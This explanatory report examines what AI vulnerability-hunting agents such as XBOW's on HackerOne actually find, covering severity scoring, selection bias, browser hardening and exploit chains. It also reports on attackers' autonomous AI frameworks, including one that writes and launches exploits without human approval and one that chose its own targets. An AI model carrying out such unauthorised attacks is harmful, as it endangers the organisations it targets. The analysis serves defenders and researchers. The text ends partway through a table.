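# Severity, vulnerability class and target hardness in bugs found by AI systems

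## Severity, vulnerability class and target hardness: the terms and the claim

A software vulnerability is an error that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never meant to allow, such as hand over another customer's records or run the outsider's own code. Many organisations pay people to find these errors, and autonomous agents, AI systems that search without a human directing each step, now look for them too. HackerOne, a company that collects vulnerability reports on behalf of other organisations, admitted the first of these agents in February 2025 and calls them hackbots. HackerOne's co-founder Prins writes in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that one of them, built by the start-up XBOW, reached the top of the US leaderboard within five months. That August XBOW (2025) claimed that an AI "can indeed perform at the highest level of security research".

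Critics looking at the same leaderboard argue that the agents mostly find common, low-severity web bugs on weakly defended targets, and that such results show little about what AI could do against a browser, an operating system or a cryptographic library. The disagreement is about the profile of the findings, meaning how a set of vulnerabilities is distributed across severity, vulnerability class and target. These properties are easy to confuse. For instance, a reader may take "critical" to mean that the target was well defended.

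### From submission to payment

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) accepts the same reports but does not pay for them. HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* compares the two to professional and volunteer work, with volunteers receiving thanks, recognition and occasionally a T-shirt. Paid programmes probably attract more experienced hunters, so their targets should have fewer easy bugs left, though the targets of a new or low-paying programme may have been searched no more thoroughly than those of a VDP.

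Either kind of programme has a scope, meaning the assets and vulnerability classes for which it accepts reports. An asset can be a web domain, a mobile app, source code or hardware. HackerOne's *Defining Scope* explains that the organisation states, for each asset, whether it wants reports and whether it will pay for them. Some classes are out of scope for nearly every programme on the platform. HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings* lists reports that the company will close as invalid unless the researcher demonstrates clear security impact. These include open redirects (links on a trusted site that forward the visitor elsewhere), missing hardening steps, and scripts that users can run only against themselves.

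GitLab makes a platform for hosting and managing source code, and its published internal procedure, *HackerOne Process*, gives a fair picture of what happens to a report. HackerOne's triage staff first work with the researcher to validate the report. A GitLab engineer then reviews that validation, usually without repeating it, and checks whether the report is a duplicate or out of scope. If the report passes these checks, the engineer calculates a severity score, records the type of weakness, suggests a bounty and opens an internal ticket for the developers. At this point GitLab pays part of the bounty for reports of medium severity and above, but nothing yet for low-severity ones. It normally makes the ticket public 90 days after it releases the patch.

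Many reports are never accepted. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a closed report can be marked resolved, duplicate, informative, not applicable or spam. Every outcome except "informative" can change the researcher's reputation, the score that determines rank on the leaderboard XBOW topped. A resolved report adds seven points, a report with no reproducible issue subtracts five, and spam subtracts ten. "Informative" often covers out-of-scope submissions and risks that the organisation has decided to tolerate. A duplicate may be a real and serious vulnerability that somebody else reported first. Counts of accepted findings therefore leave out some genuine discoveries for reasons that have little to do with the finder's skill.

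### Vulnerability classes

A vulnerability's class is the kind of programming error involved. Researchers usually label it with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of such errors. Cross-site scripting (XSS), a web flaw that lets an attacker run script in another user's browser session, is CWE-79. SQL injection, in which a database runs form input as a command, is CWE-89. Memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, has several numbers, including CWE-787 for writing past the end of a buffer, and occurs mainly in software written in C and C++. Business-logic flaws, which are errors in what an application permits, are harder to fit into the catalogue. For example, a shop's application may handle every piece of data correctly but let a customer claim the same refund twice.

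Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker runs code of their choice on a machine over a network. The term describes an outcome rather than a type of error, and errors of many classes can lead to it, so a bug's class is only a rough guide to the harm it can cause.

### Severity, and how CVSS arrives at it

A severity rating is a judgement of the harm a vulnerability could do if someone exploited it. Most raters start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a vulnerability's technical properties into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, labels scores of 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

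In CVSS version 3.1, the analyst chooses a value for each of eight base metrics. Four describe how an attacker reaches and triggers the flaw: from what distance, under what conditions, with what existing privileges, and with or without a victim's help. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, called scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary into another component, and is unrelated to the scope of a bounty programme.

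Two examples show the arithmetic. The first is a reflected XSS, in which the attacker sends the victim a link containing a script, the vulnerable site echoes the script back, and the victim's browser runs it. Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists a real case with exactly the values below. The second is an RCE that needs no login and no action by a victim.

| Base metric | Reflected XSS | Unauthenticated RCE |
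|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | Required (0.62) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | Low (0.22) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity | Low (0.22) | High (0.56) |
| Availability | None (0) | High (0.56) |

Exploitability is 8.22 times the product of the first four weights, which gives 2.84 for the XSS and 3.89 for the RCE. The three damage weights combine into an impact sub-score:

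ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

The impact sub-score (ISS) is 0.392 for the XSS and 0.915 for the RCE. If scope does not change, impact is 6.42 × ISS, which gives the RCE 5.87. If scope changes, impact is 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) minus a correction that is negligible here, which gives the XSS 2.73. The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, multiplied by 1.08 if scope has changed, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. The XSS comes to 6.007, which rounds up to 6.1 (medium), and the RCE comes to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8 (critical). Most of the gap comes from impact, because the two flaws are about equally easy to reach and needing a user to click lowers the XSS score only a little.

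### What the score leaves out

None of the eight metrics measures how hard the flaw was to find. FIRST has analysts score every metric on the assumption that the attacker has already located the vulnerability, so a bug that a free scanner finds in a minute gets the same score as one that eluded specialists for fifteen years if their technical properties match. The base metrics also don't measure the target's importance. An unauthenticated RCE scores 9.8 whether it is in a plugin run by forty hobbyists or a mail server run by governments. FIRST places the number of customers on a product line outside CVSS, and cautions in its *User Guide* against using CVSS alone to assess risk.

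Severity and target hardness are separate measures. A hardened target is software from which long expert review has removed many of the bugs and whose defences make the rest hard to exploit. A soft target has had little review and has few defences, however severe its bugs are.

The base score reflects hardness only in how difficult a flaw is to exploit, and greater difficulty lowers the score. Attack complexity is rated high rather than low when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. With high complexity, the RCE above scores 8.1 instead of 9.8. If complexity stays low but the victim must do something, such as open a web page, it scores 8.8. Both scores are rated "high" rather than "critical". A flaw in a well-defended program can therefore rank below an easily exploited one in neglected code, and a count of critical findings can overstate the achievement of whoever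 searches soft targets.

Severity on a bounty platform can also depend on the asset affected. HackerOne's *Environmental Score* describes an adjustment that weights the damage metrics by how much the organisation cares about the asset. It is on by default wherever the programme has supplied the necessary ratings. Under the version 3.1 formulas, the reflected XSS above scores 7.4 (high) on an asset whose owner rates confidentiality and integrity as highly important, and 4.6 where the owner rates both as low. An organisation can also cap the severity for an asset, so that no bug on a static marketing page counts as critical, for example. HackerOne's *CVSS 4.0* explains that the platform drops the weighting under the newer version but keeps the caps. A bounty severity can thus reflect an asset's value to its owner, but not how many people had searched that asset before.

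A bug's severity rating also depends on who assigns it. According to HackerOne's *Severity*, researchers can pick a level by judgement or calculate one, and the programme can then overrule them. GitHub tells researchers that it does not always update the severity shown on HackerOne, because it tracks its own assessment internally. Professionals can also disagree with each other. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, compares scores for vulnerabilities that HackerOne had published. For CVE-2025-23168 (a CVE is a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability), HackerOne rated the loss of confidentiality and of integrity as low, while the government's analysts rated both as high because the description listed no limiting factors. Those two changes alone raise the base score from 6.3 to 8.3, which moves the vulnerability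 from medium to high severity.

Scores also depend on the CVSS version. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU42920 Cross-site scripting in phpMyAdmin* scores an XSS in a database administration tool at 2 under CVSS 4.0, taking into account that proof-of-concept exploit code exists. Its listed properties are close to those of the XSS that scores 6.1 under version 3.1. HackerOne supports both versions, so a shift from "medium" to "low" between two sets of reports may reflect only a change of version.

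### The sceptical claim, taken apart

Doubts about AI findings centered on XBOW. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports the view that the system had been finding many low-level, low-impact bugs and would probably struggle with more complex ones. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states that XSS accounted for 90% of XBOW's leaderboard score. That figure comes second-hand from a colleague of the post's author, who used the leaderboard's category filter, and most of the underlying reports were hidden. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues more generally that vulnerabilities with real business risk are rarely single, obvious flaws.

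People closer to the systems concede part of this. In the Hacker News discussion of summarity's *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, the XBOW researcher who posts as moyix granted that there was "a lot of XSS" but said that many findings were critical, including RCE and SQL injection. Prins, writing in mid-2025 about the agents of that time, said that hackbots were getting better at "low and medium-severity issues" and were effective at "certain types" of vulnerability.

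Taken apart, the sceptics' argument has three premises:

- **Class:** the findings belong mostly to common web classes, XSS above all.
- **Severity:** most of them are low or medium.
- **Target:** they come mostly from soft targets.

Severity, vulnerability class and target hardness can vary independently. Class and severity tend to move together, since a typical XSS is a medium, but neither shows how hard the target was. A critical RCE in an obscure plugin contradicts only the severity premise, while a low-severity memory error in a cryptographic library that experts have read for twenty years contradicts only the target premise. When moyix answers the critics with a list of critical findings, he addresses severity but not whether the hosts were well defended, which matters most for a question about hardened targets.

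Sceptics also draw two conclusions, one weaker than the other. The weaker one is that the findings provide little information about hardened targets. This more or less follows if the target premise is true, because results almost entirely from soft targets are a poor guide to performance on anything else. The stronger conclusion, which CyberScoop's critics lean towards, is that the systems could not handle a hardened target if someone tried them on one. The three premises would not establish this even if they were all true. It would take evidence that someone had run the systems on hard targets containing bugs, and that they found nothing or much less than capable people found in the same targets.

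### How selection shapes a profile

A simple model shows why the ambitious conclusion needs more. For any category of findings (a class, a severity band, a kind of target):

expected findings = targets searched × bugs per target × chance of detection × chance of confirmation × chance of acceptance

Only the chance of detection directly reflects the system's ability to find bugs. In an invented case where confirmation and acceptance are certain, a system detects 40% of the bugs on any host. Its operators run it on 900 soft hosts, which average 0.5 bugs each, and 100 hard hosts, which average 0.05. A rival system also detects 40% of bugs on soft hosts but none on hard ones.

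| | Soft hosts | Hard hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts searched | 900 | 100 |
| Bugs present | 450 | 5 |
| Reported by the system that detects 40% everywhere | 180 | 2 |
| Reported by the system with no ability on hard hosts | 180 | 0 |

The two systems differ almost completely on the point in dispute, yet their profiles are nearly the same, with about 99% soft findings for one and 100% for the other. Chance could make the profiles identical. If the more able system has an independent 40% chance of finding each of the five bugs on hard hosts, it will miss all five about one time in thirteen and produce exactly the same record as the other system. Comparing rates per host does not make the inference valid either. The more able system reports 0.2 bugs per soft host and 0.02 per hard host, a tenfold drop that occurs entirely because bugs are scarcer on hard hosts.

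Their results would differ if the assignment changed. If both systems were run on 900 hard hosts with the same density of bugs, the first should report about 18 bugs, while the second would still report none.

The numbers are invented, but skewed assignments are fairly common among human bug hunters. Laszka (2018) summarises a study of public bounty programmes on HackerOne by Maillart and colleagues, which found that rewards do not keep pace with the growing difficulty of finding bugs. Hunters therefore tend to move to newly launched programmes, where bugs are easier to find. An operator who wants a high place on a leaderboard has the same reason to send an AI agent to new programmes.

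The need to confirm bugs skews the mix of classes found. An agent built on a language model can produce convincing reports of bugs that do not exist, so its builders add a validator, an automatic check that a reported vulnerability is real. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, sorted these checks by how much help they need from the target's owner. XSS needs none, since loading the page in a tester's browser shows whether the script runs. The most dependable check for RCE is to plant a secret file on the server beforehand and see whether the agent can fetch it, which requires the owner's cooperation. Cruder checks exist for RCE and SQL injection, but they produce somewhat more false alarms. For higher-level flaws, such as one user reaching another's data, someone has to plant the secrets by hand.

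Suppose, again with invented figures, that a set of websites contains 200 XSS bugs and 200 flaws that expose one user's data to another, and that an agent detects 40% of each. Its validator confirms 90% of the detected XSS bugs and 15% of the detected data-exposure flaws, and programmes accept 90% of the reports it submits. The agent ends up with about 65 accepted XSS reports and 11 accepted data-exposure reports. XSS makes up 86% of its accepted reports, even though it detects both kinds of bug equally well. Failure to confirm a bug is a limitation for a product that sells reliable reports, but it matters less to an attacker, who can simply try the exploit.

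Counts of accepted reports have their own biases. Open redirects are easy to confirm automatically, but HackerOne's programmes close most of them as invalid, so few appear among accepted findings however many an agent detects. Duplicates are also excluded, although a vulnerability found twice is just as exploitable until its owner fixes it. Programmes also change their terms, which affects where hunters and agents look as well as what they earn. SecurityWeek reports that Google cut its Chrome bounties and raised its Android ones on 30 April 2026, citing AI as the reason for both changes.

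The model assumes that AI systems are as likely to detect a bug on a hard host as on a soft one. This assumption favors the systems, and there is good reason to doubt it. The bugs left in heavily reviewed code are those that earlier reviewers and tools missed, so each is likely to be harder to spot, and there are likely to be fewer of them. A real system that detects 40% of the bugs on soft hosts might detect 4% on hard ones, or none. A count of accepted reports is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, so 180 findings on soft hosts do not show that a system is ready for hard ones. Estimating the chance of detection on hard hosts requires knowing how many of them the system searched and roughly how many bugs were there to find.

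## What attackers exploit, and what makes a target hard

To judge how much AI findings reveal about serious attacks, it helps to know what attackers break into. Some records count only zero-days, which attackers used before a patch existed. Catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) also include n-days, which attackers used after disclosure.

### Which products attackers exploit

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hacking groups, reviews each year's zero-days. Its review for 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90. A record 43 were in enterprise technology, the software and appliances that organisations run, including 21 in security and networking products. The other 47 were in end-user products. Of all 90, 39 were in operating systems for computers and phones, and less than 10% were in browsers.

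GTIG also tries to work out who used each zero-day. In 2025, for the first time, it attributed more of them to commercial surveillance vendors, which build and sell spyware, than to state espionage groups. It linked at least ten to Chinese espionage groups alone, so the vendors' total must be eleven or more. It attributed another nine to financially motivated groups.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analysed the 495 vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) in the first half of 2026. A third were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and a large share of those were in WordPress plugins. The VulnCheck figures below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

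| Product type | Google: zero-days, 2025 | VulnCheck: KEVs, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All products | 90 | 495 |
| Content management systems | no separate count | 163 |
| Network edge devices | 14 | 68 |
| Operating systems | 39 | 44 |
| Server software | no separate count | 40 |
| Browsers | under 10% | outside the ten largest categories |

Operating systems make up over 40% of the zero-days but only 9% of the KEVs. Much of the difference comes from n-days, which are exploited after the flaw is published. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), only 116 of the 495 KEVs showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, and 148 first showed it more than a year later. To exploit published flaws, attackers need systems whose owners have not updated them, and these include many small websites.

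Network edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, sit between an organisation's network and the internet. They account for 14% of exploited vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's figures, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports the same share for edge and security appliances in Google's September 2026 analysis. That is about 20 of the 141 that Google recorded between January and August, a total given in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). These are shares of vulnerabilities, not breaches, and one flaw in a popular firewall can expose thousands of networks. The security vendor TrendAI cites a 2025 Verizon report in which edge devices accounted for 22% of the breaches that involved exploiting a vulnerability, up from 3% a year earlier.

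The gap between Google's 141 exploited vulnerabilities in eight months and VulnCheck's 495 in six also shows how much a total depends on who is looking for exploitation. Patchstack and Wordfence, two firms that specialise in WordPress security, were the first to report exploitation for 90 of VulnCheck's entries. Garrity links the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to the same firms, which had begun assigning CVE numbers to plugin flaws on a large scale. Spyware vendors have a strong incentive to keep their exploits out of such catalogues, and Charrier and colleagues suspect that attackers have become better at hiding browser exploits. These counts therefore probably overrepresent website flaws and underrepresent flaws in phones and browsers.

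### Representative of which attacks?

A criminal who wants to infect ten thousand websites can skip any that are hard to break into, so mass exploitation tends to hit soft targets. A spyware vendor whose customer wants to read one particular person's messages has to defeat whatever defences that person's phone has.

State espionage falls somewhere between these cases. The spies usually want one particular organisation, but they can use any way into it. Just over half of the zero-days that GTIG attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 were in edge devices and security appliances. Common flaws in such products included missing input checks and incomplete authorisation, which Charrier and colleagues describe as basic and fixable. Most edge devices also cannot run the detection software that organisations install on laptops and servers, so an intruder can stay for a long time. Espionage requires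 attacks on hardened targets more often than mass exploitation does, but this is much truer of spyware vendors than of state groups.

Different kinds of attackers can exploit the same flaw. Tenable's *Edge infrastructure under siege* warns that ransomware operators exploit the same edge vulnerabilities as state groups. Criminals sometimes find or buy zero-days too. Extortionists using the CL0P name exploited Oracle's business software from August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch.

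WordPress plugin flaws found by AI are therefore fairly representative of what attackers use against websites. They are a weaker guide to intrusions through firewalls and a very poor one to phone spyware. They may still be representative of most attacks that a typical organisation faces, despite sceptics' claims to the contrary.

### How a browser resists attack

A browser is a useful example of a hardened target because it routinely runs code written by strangers. Almost every web page contains scripts, which the browser executes on the visitor's machine. An attacker must get past several obstacles to reach the visitor's files from a malicious page.

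The first is that bugs are scarce. Browser makers pay people to review the code, and they run fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs and record which ones crash it. After years of this, the remaining bugs tend to need an unusual combination of events, such as a script deleting an object while another part of the browser is still drawing it. The browser then uses memory it has already freed, an error called use-after-free. New bugs still appear because developers keep adding code.

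To turn a bug that crashes the browser into one that runs their own code, attackers must get their data into the right place in memory and make the program jump to an address they choose. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) shuffles the locations of code and data, so an attacker often needs a second flaw that leaks an address. Control-flow integrity stops the program before it jumps somewhere its developers didn't intend. Some processors also support pointer authentication, which attaches a cryptographic signature to an address, so an attacker who overwrites the address must also forge the signature. These protections leave the bug in place but make it much harder to exploit.

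An attacker who gets past these defenses can run code in the renderer, the process that handles the page's content. The browser keeps the renderer in a sandbox, where the operating system allows it to do very little, so it has to go through a more privileged process for anything else, such as opening a file. Escaping the sandbox usually takes another vulnerability, in something the renderer can still reach. Charrier and colleagues examined the browser sandbox escapes that came to light in 2025 and found that all of them exploited components of the underlying operating system or hardware, rather than attacking the sandbox in general.

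Attackers therefore build exploit chains, which combine several vulnerabilities to achieve what none could alone. In one chain that GTIG observed against Android phones, the first bug was in Chrome's renderer. The second, in a graphics library for Qualcomm chips, let the attackers run code in Chrome's graphics process. The third was in the chip's driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

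Every link also has to work on a stranger's device, often without the attacker knowing its exact software version. If the links succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances for each link. Three links that each work 80% of the time all work together 51% of the time, and three that each work 95% of the time do so 86% of the time. A failed attempt may crash the browser, and the crash report can lead the browser's developer to the flaw.

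Exploit chains also stop working sooner than single exploits, because a patch for any one link can break the chain. If defenders have, say, a 5% chance each month of fixing any given flaw, a single vulnerability has a 74% chance of lasting six months, while a three-link chain has a 40% chance.

Because these chances multiply, a gain in skill raises the success rate more for attacks that need a chain of flaws. A team with a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw for any one link within a year will manage a one-flaw attack half the time and a three-link chain one time in eight. If the chance per link rises to 80%, success at the one-flaw attack grows by a factor of 1.6, and success at the chain by a factor of four. A system that is moderately good at every link can therefore look almost harmless against browsers and then improve quickly. In practice the links call for different skills, and a team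 that is excellent at finding renderer bugs may find none in kernel drivers.

A browser bug credited to an AI system is usually evidence about one link in an exploit chain. How much it shows about the system's ability to attack browsers depends on which link it is and on whether the system also produced a working exploit and the rest of the chain.

### Soft parts of hard products

How hard a product is to attack depends on the route an attacker takes into it, so its reputation can be misleading. Modern phones are among the better-defended consumer products, yet Charrier and colleagues describe an exploit for Samsung phones that needed only one memory bug, which they call "both powerful and quite shallow". The attackers hid the exploit in image files and apparently sent some of them over WhatsApp. Once an image was on the phone, a Samsung service would open it with a library called Quram.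 Because the service did this without a sandbox and Samsung had built Quram without control-flow protections, the one bug was enough to reach all the photos and videos on the device.

A long exploit chain does not prove that a target was hard. In late 2025 GTIG obtained a three-stage exploit for SonicWall's remote-access appliances. It bypassed the login, sent a forged data object that made the server run commands, and then used a local flaw to take full control. SonicWall had already patched the first two flaws, so only the last was a zero-day. The attacker had built the forged object with ysoserial, a common tool for the purpose. Injection flaws and unsafe handling of data objects often give reliable remote code execution without the memory manipulation that a browser exploit requires.

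### What a price can say about hardness

Hardness can't be measured directly, so people often estimate it from what buyers pay for a flaw or an exploit, which works up to a point. Suppose a researcher's time costs $20,000 a month, and an exploit would take six months with a 50% chance of success. The researcher needs a price of at least $240,000 to break even on average. If someone regularly sells such exploits for less, they must cost less to produce. If a buyer offers $240,000 and nobody comes forward, the work may cost more, or the people who can do it may have better offers.

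The easiest prices to find are in bounty tables, where software makers list what they pay for each kind of flaw, usually more for a demonstrated sandbox escape than for a memory error alone. Many bounties don't require a working exploit, so they mostly pay for finding a bug rather than building an exploit chain. Researchers may also accept less than an exploit would fetch elsewhere because reporting to the maker is legal and earns them credit. Bounties also depend on the maker's budget. When Google cut its Chrome bounties in April 2026 and cited AI, bugs in Chrome may have become easier to find, or Google may have expected more reports than it wanted to pay for at the old rates.

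Brokers, who buy exploits and resell them to governments and other customers, come closer to pricing a full chain. Their customers want something that works reliably and that nobody else knows about. But the prices brokers advertise are generally maximums, and the actual deals are secret. Demand also distorts prices as a measure of hardness. An exploit for a popular phone is expensive partly because so many surveillance targets carry that phone, while an exploit for equally well-defended software that runs in a few laboratories might have no buyers.

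Exploit contests such as Pwn2Own ask competitors to break into an up-to-date product in front of judges, with a limited number of attempts. A win is good evidence that the exploit works, which a bounty payment often is not. However, the organisers choose the products and set the prizes, and a win doesn't show how many months the winner spent preparing or how many others tried and gave up. A prize may go unclaimed because nobody could win it, or because anyone who could win it chose to sell the exploit to a broker instead.

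Rare exploitation is also an ambiguous sign that a product is hard to attack. Charrier and colleagues take the fall in browser zero-days as a sign that hardening works, but add that attackers may only be hiding better. For a less popular product, a low count may mean that attackers weren't interested. It is safer to combine prices with facts about the code, such as how long capable people have searched it, how many bugs they still find, and how many more flaws an attacker would need after the first.

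### What attackers' own AI agents find

Attackers now run AI agents, which gives some evidence of what these systems do outside a bounty programme's rules. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) covers several open-source frameworks, including ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. They were originally built for penetration testing, in which a client authorises an attack on its own systems. Such a framework coordinates several agents that scan a target, look for a weakness, write code to exploit it and change tactics if the attempt fails.

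The weaknesses attackers exploit are mostly simple. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes the report as listing "low-complexity vulnerabilities" among those the frameworks can find and exploit. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told reporters that attackers for the most part "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale.

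The victims still include important organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in government, defence, healthcare and energy, among other sectors. Rediff reports that Google saw CAIRN in intrusion activity against US aerospace organisations. Even a defence contractor can run an unpatched web application, so a system that can only attack soft targets can still do serious harm.

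The most autonomous framework in Google's account is exploit_agent, which GTIG found on a server its operator had left exposed. It connects to several language models and compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch. It tries to work out from the differences what the developers fixed, then drafts an exploit and runs it without human approval. Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers fully automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

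"Discovery" has a limited meaning here because the patch already shows roughly where the flaw is. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that language models do well at this work because the attacker can point them at a small body of material, such as code versions, release notes and published research, whereas a search for zero-days requires much broader analysis. The server also held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google did not establish that an exploit from the framework was used to steal it.

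In a case from May 2026, an attacker's agent running on the DeepSeek model chose its own targets. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the agent's log. The agent picked a published flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, and downloaded a public exploit for it. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, but attacking it took no original research. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*, which appears to describe the same operation, adds that the exploit failed because of configuration mismatches and the agent switched to another automation tool, n8n. When login checks blocked it there, the human operator took over and attacked exposed perimeter systems by conventional means.

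In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google said it had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that. Many other attempts have failed. After developers patched two flaws on 21 October in PHP, a programming language for websites, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online, and security teams had to check them one by one.

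An attacker who can get into a defence contractor through an old web application has no reason to spend months building a chain of browser exploits. The lack of such chains in Google's account is therefore weak evidence that AI systems could not help to build one. Google is also more likely to notice careless operators. It says current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces. A spyware vendor that used AI to find a flaw in a phone would try to leave no traces.

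## XBOW's reports on HackerOne in 2025

Attackers rarely publish what their agents find, but XBOW has released some figures on its own agent's findings. The agent topped HackerOne's US leaderboard, then the global one for the second quarter of 2025. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* explains how the company picked targets and checked findings, and what happened to the nearly 1,060 reports it submitted. The agent had no inside knowledge of the sites, so it had roughly the same information as an outside attacker.

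### How XBOW chose its targets

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, more than a start-up could search closely. XBOW began with the programmes' scopes. Software can't always read these directly, so XBOW used language models and some manual work to turn them into a database of domains. This sometimes went wrong, and one programme removed XBOW because its rules forbade automatic scanners.

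XBOW then expanded each domain into its subdomains. A large company may run hundreds of hosts under one domain, from its main shop to a long-neglected test server. A scoring system ranked the hosts by their appearance, their underlying technology, how they answered or redirected requests, whether they had login forms, and how many endpoints (addresses that accept requests) the agent could reach. It also accounted for protections such as a web application firewall (WAF), which blocks requests resembling known attacks.

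Many of these hosts were near copies of each other. To group them, XBOW compared their content using SimHash, which gives similar documents similar fingerprints, and compared screenshots to find sites that looked alike. It could then concentrate on one site from each group, which should have kept a bug present on twenty test copies from being reported twenty times. XBOW does not say whether it also grouped installations of the same commercial product at different organisations.

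XBOW ranked hosts to "maximize our return on investment". It has not published the weights, so a firewall may have raised or lowered a host's score. Either way, the hosts it searched were not a random sample of those on HackerOne. XBOW also has not said how many hosts it searched, so outsiders can't work out how often the agent found something on a given kind of host.

An earlier test gave the company a reason to spread its effort widely. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) describes 104 web hacking challenges that XBOW commissioned from outside firms. XBOW's agent solved 85% of them, the same share as the best of five professional testers. That tester did better than the agent on the hardest challenges, but the agent beat all five testers on the easy and medium ones. De Moor, who founded XBOW, says most real-world vulnerabilities correspond to the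 easier levels. If he is right, an agent with these strengths will find more bugs by testing many ordinary hosts than by working on a few difficult ones.

Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, described the platform as offering "thousands of real, hardened targets". That seems generous, since XBOW itself says the targets ranged from cutting-edge technology to 30-year-old legacy systems. Waisman also says that large production systems are usually bigger and more complex than the open-source web applications XBOW had tested before. This is plausible, but a complex site isn't necessarily hardened, and complexity often gives an attacker more places to look. A commenter on Hacker News argued that most HackerOne programmes pay little and don't attract the industry's best people. This is one anonymous opinion, though it fits the research on how human hunters choose programmes.

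### What the validators can check

XBOW uses validators because vulnerabilities are rare, and even an accurate test for something rare gives mostly false positives. Dolan-Gavitt explained this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 healthy people also test positive, so only about 1% of the positive results are correct. A language model that judged web pages with the same accuracy would likewise report far more false positives than real vulnerabilities.

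XBOW therefore has the agent supply evidence that a separate validator can test. For XSS, the evidence is a URL, plus a saved login session if the flaw is behind a login. A headless browser, which has no visible window, opens the URL. The injected script should open a dialog box with an agreed message, and the validator confirms that the box appears and comes from the expected host.

Other vulnerability classes have similar checks. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets a site to store a bad page and serve it to other visitors. The validator sends a normal request ten times to establish the usual response, then sends an altered request that should produce an error. If a normal request now returns the same error, the site has stored the bad page. For SQL injection, the agent can supply two requests that should make the database pause, one for a second and the other for five. The validator replays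 both and measures the difference. A flaw that shows one customer another customer's invoice is harder to check, because the page loads normally and the validator has no information about who is allowed to see it.

In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, Prins says that hackbots consistently do well on "deterministic issues". His examples include XSS, RCE, XML external entity injection (XXE) and server-side request forgery (SSRF). In XXE, a crafted document makes a server open files or addresses it shouldn't. In SSRF, an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. Several of these classes can be very serious, so favoring bugs that can be checked mechanically doesn't mean favoring mild ones. On HackerOne, however, XSS had an advantage because XBOW could confirm it reliably without the site owner's help.

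The checks were not perfect. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, the agent submitted an address that was itself a script, so the dialog box appeared without any flaw in the site. XBOW's security team also reviewed every finding before submission, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. XBOW's acceptance rate therefore reflects the combined work of the agent, the validators and the human reviewers. The company has not said how many findings its reviewers rejected.

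### How severe the reports were

XBOW published severity ratings for the reports it had submitted over 90 days.

| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 54 | 6% |
| High | 242 | 27% |
| Medium | 524 | 59% |
| Low | 65 | 7% |
| Total | 885 | 100% |

Thirty-three percent of XBOW's reports were high or critical severity, against about 28% of all valid reports on the platform according to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*. On these figures, most of the findings were medium severity, not low as the sceptics say.

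But the ratings may not describe accepted bugs. XBOW also published the outcomes of its submissions, apparently for the whole campaign. Among these outcomes, "triaged" means a programme had acknowledged the bug but not yet resolved it.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| Pending review | 125 |
| New | 33 |
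| Total listed | 1,044 |

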